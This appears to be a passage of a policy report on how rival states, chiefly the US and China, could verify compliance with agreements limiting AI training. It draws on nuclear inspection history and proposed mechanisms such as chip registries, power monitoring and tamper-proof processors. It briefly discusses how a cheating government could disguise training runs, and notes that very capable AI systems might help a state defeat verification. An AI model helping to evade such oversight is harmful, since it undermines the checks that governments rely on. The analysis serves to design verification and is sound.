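| | Regulator and company | Rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | The law lets the regulator demand records, and a court can often order more | The treaty sets the limits, and a state can refuse or withdraw |
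| Penalties | Fines, loss of the market, prosecution of staff | Protests, sanctions, an end to the agreement |
| Access to sites and staff | Legal powers, and employees who can go to court | Agreed visits, for which the host can prepare its staff |
| Skill of a possible deceiver | A company whose suppliers and staff may talk | A government with intelligence services and billions to spend |
| Who sees the secrets | Officials with a duty of secrecy | Experts from a rival, who could pass them to their own laboratories |
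| After a suspected breach | An investigation, a decision and an appeal | Negotiation, while each side decides whether to keep complying |

Rival powers have no judge above them. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on a state that breaks a treaty, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions.

Not every domestic regulator has the powers in the table. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* says the accord six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't legally compel them to do anything. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Chinese regulators, by contrast, can inspect the training data and algorithms behind generative AI services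 for the public, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A government that doesn't know what its own companies are training can't make a reliable declaration about them to treaty partners, however honest it is.

Some cases fall between the two settings. When the European Commission asks a Chinese developer for records, it can fine the company, but the data centre, the staff and most of the outside evidence may be in China.

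### One signed record in both settings

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical 8,000-chip run signs a record listing 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 5.76 million chip-hours and the hash of the weights, and has it timestamped the same day. The developer's regulator and a rival state then both read this record.

| Evidence | Value to the regulator | Value to the rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Ties the company to a statement that can bring a fine | Low, because the government could order the company to sign or take its key |
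| Timestamp | Good, if the service is independent | Low, if the service is in the same country |
| Cloud invoice and electricity bill | Good evidence of chip-hours | Low, because the government could have both rewritten |
| Employees' silence | Some, if the law protects whistleblowers | Little, if speaking to foreigners could mean prison |
| Retraining part of the run | Strong | Strong, if the rival trusts the computers |

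A regulator benefits from several sources that could contradict each other. Suppose a cloud provider, an electricity supplier and a timestamping service would each confirm a false figure 20% of the time. If they decide independently, all three confirm it only 0.8% of the time. If one ministry controls all three, they all lie or all tell the truth, so the second and third records add nothing to the first.

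A government could make a training record's timestamp much more convincing by sending the record's hash to its rival on the day of the run, but the recorded figure might still have been false from the start. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise concludes that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight and verification, even within one country.

### What nuclear inspectors learned after 1991

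Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. In Iraq, they regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same centre.

The Security Council gave inspectors much wider access after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. They found a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. That September, they found weapon design documents in a Baghdad building, and Iraqi officials held them in the car park for four days, trying to get the papers back. Iraq's records were excellent evidence once inspectors could choose which ones to read, but they got that choice only because Iraq had been defeated.

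In its first declaration, submitted in May 1992, North Korea reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel once, in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory and analysed the particles. Separated plutonium slowly produces the element americium, so the proportion of americium shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several separations over about three years. The inspectors knew that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

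The IAEA, relying partly on American satellite images, asked North Korea to let it inspect two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later suspended its withdrawal, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Detection worked, but it didn't stop the programme. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat a refusal to co-operate as a breach in itself, and presume that the state has something to hide. Such a rule wouldn't settle what the other states could do about a refusal.

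North Korea's false plutonium declaration still helped the inspectors because it was specific enough for a laboratory to contradict. A declaration of only "a small amount" would have been harder to disprove. Similarly, a verifier can check an exact training transcript by rerunning the training, but can't do much with a broad range of dataset sizes.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but it disclosed the weapons only in March 1993. Inspectors then had to establish that it hadn't hidden any of the enriched uranium. South Africa had destroyed many documents about the weapons, but it still had the enrichment plant's operating records. Inspectors used these to work out how much uranium the plant could have produced, and compared the result with the declared stock. The government also let them visit undeclared sites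 and speak to former staff. They found no sign that the declaration was incomplete, but they needed both the old records and a government that wanted them to succeed.

The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997 to help inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activities. A state that accepts it must declare more, including uranium mines, research without nuclear material and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can take samples, and they can usually visit other buildings at a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for an inspection. The state can cover commercially sensitive equipment during a visit, as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but doing so is voluntary, and North Korea never has.

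### Counting missiles

The United States and Russia checked each other's weapons without an international agency. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, they exchanged lists of their long-range missiles and bombers twice a year. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and each country told the other when it moved or destroyed one.

Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, for example, the inspectors picked a missile, and the host opened the top so they could count the warheads. The host could cover the warheads first, which hid their design but not their number. Because the inspectors chose the missile on arrival, a false entry anywhere on the list might be discovered. Both countries also used satellites and agreed not to interfere with each other's.

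An earlier treaty allowed closer monitoring of production. For about two decades from 1988, American inspectors lived next to a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile out.

These arrangements lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later. Without inspections, satellites could still count missile silos but couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried.

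For AI chips, the closest equivalent would be a registry with a serial number for each chip, random visits to data centres and inspectors at the gates of chip factories. These would check where the chips are. Checking what the chips do is harder for several reasons:

- New START limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while AI chips number in the millions.
- A missile is a weapon every day of the year. A chip can do permitted work in the morning and forbidden work in the afternoon.
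- Plutonium particles can reveal work from years earlier. A chip keeps no such trace unless someone has arranged for it to record one.
- Inspectors can lock up plutonium after they find it. As Shavit notes, anyone who has a forbidden model's weights can copy them without detection.

An honest state could still prove a specific claim about a past training run by letting its rival repeat part of the run. The rival's software would then handle the data and weights, which are probably more sensitive than the number of warheads on a missile.

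### Access instead of new technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, considers how the American and Chinese governments could check each other. It assumes that a cheating government would spend billions of dollars and have physical access to its own chips. Such a government might slow its training by 20% to disguise it as ordinary use of a finished model, a slowdown few companies would accept. Scher and Thiergart therefore want checks that make a forbidden run take at least 100 times longer.

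They rate how feasible each mechanism is and estimate how long it would take to prepare:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time to prepare | What the inspected state has to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year | A full list, with updates after each sale |
| Counting chips in data centres | High | Under 1 year | Visits by foreign inspectors |
| Registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year | Storage of everything needed to repeat each run |
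| Joint monitoring at data-centre gates | High | Under 2 years | A permanent foreign presence |
| Power measurements matched to approved work | High | Under 2 years | Temporary access to the code |
| Partial re-running in a mutually trusted data centre | Medium | 1 to 5 years | Transfer of the transcript to a shared site |
| A secure processor next to each AI chip | Medium | 2 to 5 years | New hardware in its data centres |

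The ratings date from November 2024 and assume strong political support for an agreement, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but worldwide. A "high" rating therefore means that engineers could build a system, not that governments are likely to accept it. No such system seems to be operating between the United States and China two years later.

The mechanisms that could start soonest generally require the most access. Scher and Thiergart write that if the technology for a discreet check isn't ready, inspectors can read the code running on the chips. This needs very little research, but it exposes information that a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

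Inspectors who measure power would need this access only occasionally. They would first read the code for an approved job and record how much power the chips draw while running it. In later inspections, they would compare the power draw with that record. They would have to return whenever the operator changed its software, and they might not be certain that the chips were running the code they had been shown. To protect the code, the inspectors could live at the site and have limited communication with their home country.

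Partial re-running would use a shared cluster like the one described earlier, which outputs only whether the retrained segments match the transcript. Scher and Thiergart call such a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order", because both governments must believe nothing can leak from it.

The 80 chips needed to retrain 1% of the hypothetical training run would fit in a small room, which two teams of guards could watch more easily than a normal data centre. The governments would still have to agree on where to put it. A site in either country would give the host's intelligence service an advantage, and a site in a third country would involve that country's service too.

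*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, is also fairly optimistic. Even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, it finds that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative advances in technology. Some could use existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new equipment.

### Who builds the checking hardware

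A checking device has to satisfy both governments. The inspectors' government worries that the host has rigged it to approve everything, while the host worries that it will send secrets abroad. Britain and Norway worked on a similar problem in nuclear disarmament and jointly designed a radiation detector that shows inspectors only a green or red light, so they can check for weapons plutonium without seeing the measurements.

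Random selection can help with the first fear. Suppose the host builds ten identical devices, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host rigged one of the ten, there is a 90% chance that the inspectors take it apart. But they also have to recognise the rigging, which is hard in an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors.

The origin of the chips makes this worse. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any. China would probably be just as unwilling to trust an American chip to report on its laboratories, and the United States would be unlikely to trust a Chinese one.

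Scher and Thiergart favour a separate processor next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could be much slower and simpler than the AI chip, so experts from both countries would have a better chance of understanding all of it. It might take one to two years to develop the devices, then another year to produce them and fit them to existing chips. Baker and colleagues want the designs for checking hardware to be open and heavily vetted. They also list the research needed to confirm that a finished chip matches its design, such as a method for comparing a scan of the chip with the published plans.

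### Objections and replies

Governments have rejected intrusive inspections before, even when they wanted an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests in 1963 but couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which needed intrusive verification. An AI agreement could similarly cover only what is easy to observe, such as the number of large data centres.

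Inspectors may not need to see much. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* proposes that the two sides define a few narrow claims to be checked, while keeping weights, data and unrelated details private. An essay in Lawfare argues that cryptography lets one state run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to the other. This is right in principle, but such proofs are still far too slow for training large models, so inspection in a guarded room is more practical for now.

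The speed of AI development is a more serious problem. The IAEA took 11 months after North Korea's declaration to formally find it in breach. In that time, 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation could perform about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 100 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Better training methods also make a fixed compute limit less meaningful each year. Scher and Thiergart accept that most of their mechanisms need years of research and that very capable AI systems might help a state defeat those mechanisms.

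Governments can shorten the delay by doing the research before they need it. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. An agreement could also require an operator to switch off the disputed chips until inspectors have an explanation. Scher and Thiergart rate emergency shutdowns as highly feasible, since a power meter can confirm that the chips are off. A shutdown would limit the damage at a known site, but it can be very expensive, so a rival might make false accusations to force one.

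Neither measure helps with a site that nobody knows about. Scher and Thiergart estimate that servers with 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A reactor like those on some aircraft carriers could supply that much, so a hidden site wouldn't need the public grid. They think secret data centres are too easy to build for verification to rely mainly on searches, except perhaps when the limit is above 50,000 chips.

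One proposal is to track chips from the factory and monitor the specialised machines that make them. That should work reasonably well for new chips if all the producing countries, including China, take part. It would miss chips that a state acquired before the tracking began, which inspectors could find only through sales records, informants or luck.

Intelligence services are a partial substitute, since a state can use them without the other's permission. American satellite images helped the IAEA in North Korea. But Baker and colleagues note that intelligence is harder for third parties to check, and a government may not want to publish it if that would expose an informant.

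The alternative to an imperfect check may be no agreement. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause too. Verification that catches only very large violations might still ease part of that worry.

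### Where the US–China talks stand

The dialogue began with a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the meeting, while the United States at first issued no matching statement. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip export controls were not part of those talks.

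The two governments announced an agreement during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The agreement sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November" according to the Chinese one. Neither text mentions inspections, training records or any other way for either government to check what the other reports.

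In a speech shortly before the leaders met again, Bessent said he expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is the closest the published agenda comes to verification. Shared tests would let both sides measure models the same way, but each would still choose which models to test and which results to pass on.

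Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement would be extremely hard to verify, since an inspector would have to see how each military's command systems work in a crisis.

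*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted moderate safety regulations. There seems to be no public report of a separate session of the dialogue in November, so it isn't clear whether the leaders' meeting was the promised exchange.

The incident channel will depend on self-reporting. Lee and Hedlin think binding, verifiable agreements are a long way off. They see a more urgent problem in American and Chinese companies not giving their own governments the information such a channel needs. They add that the main federal body for testing AI in the United States has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

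Researchers outside government are trying to put verification on the agenda. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, examine three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, and they discuss how the two countries could do that research in a way both trust. The research could begin before either government has agreed to any limit on AI.
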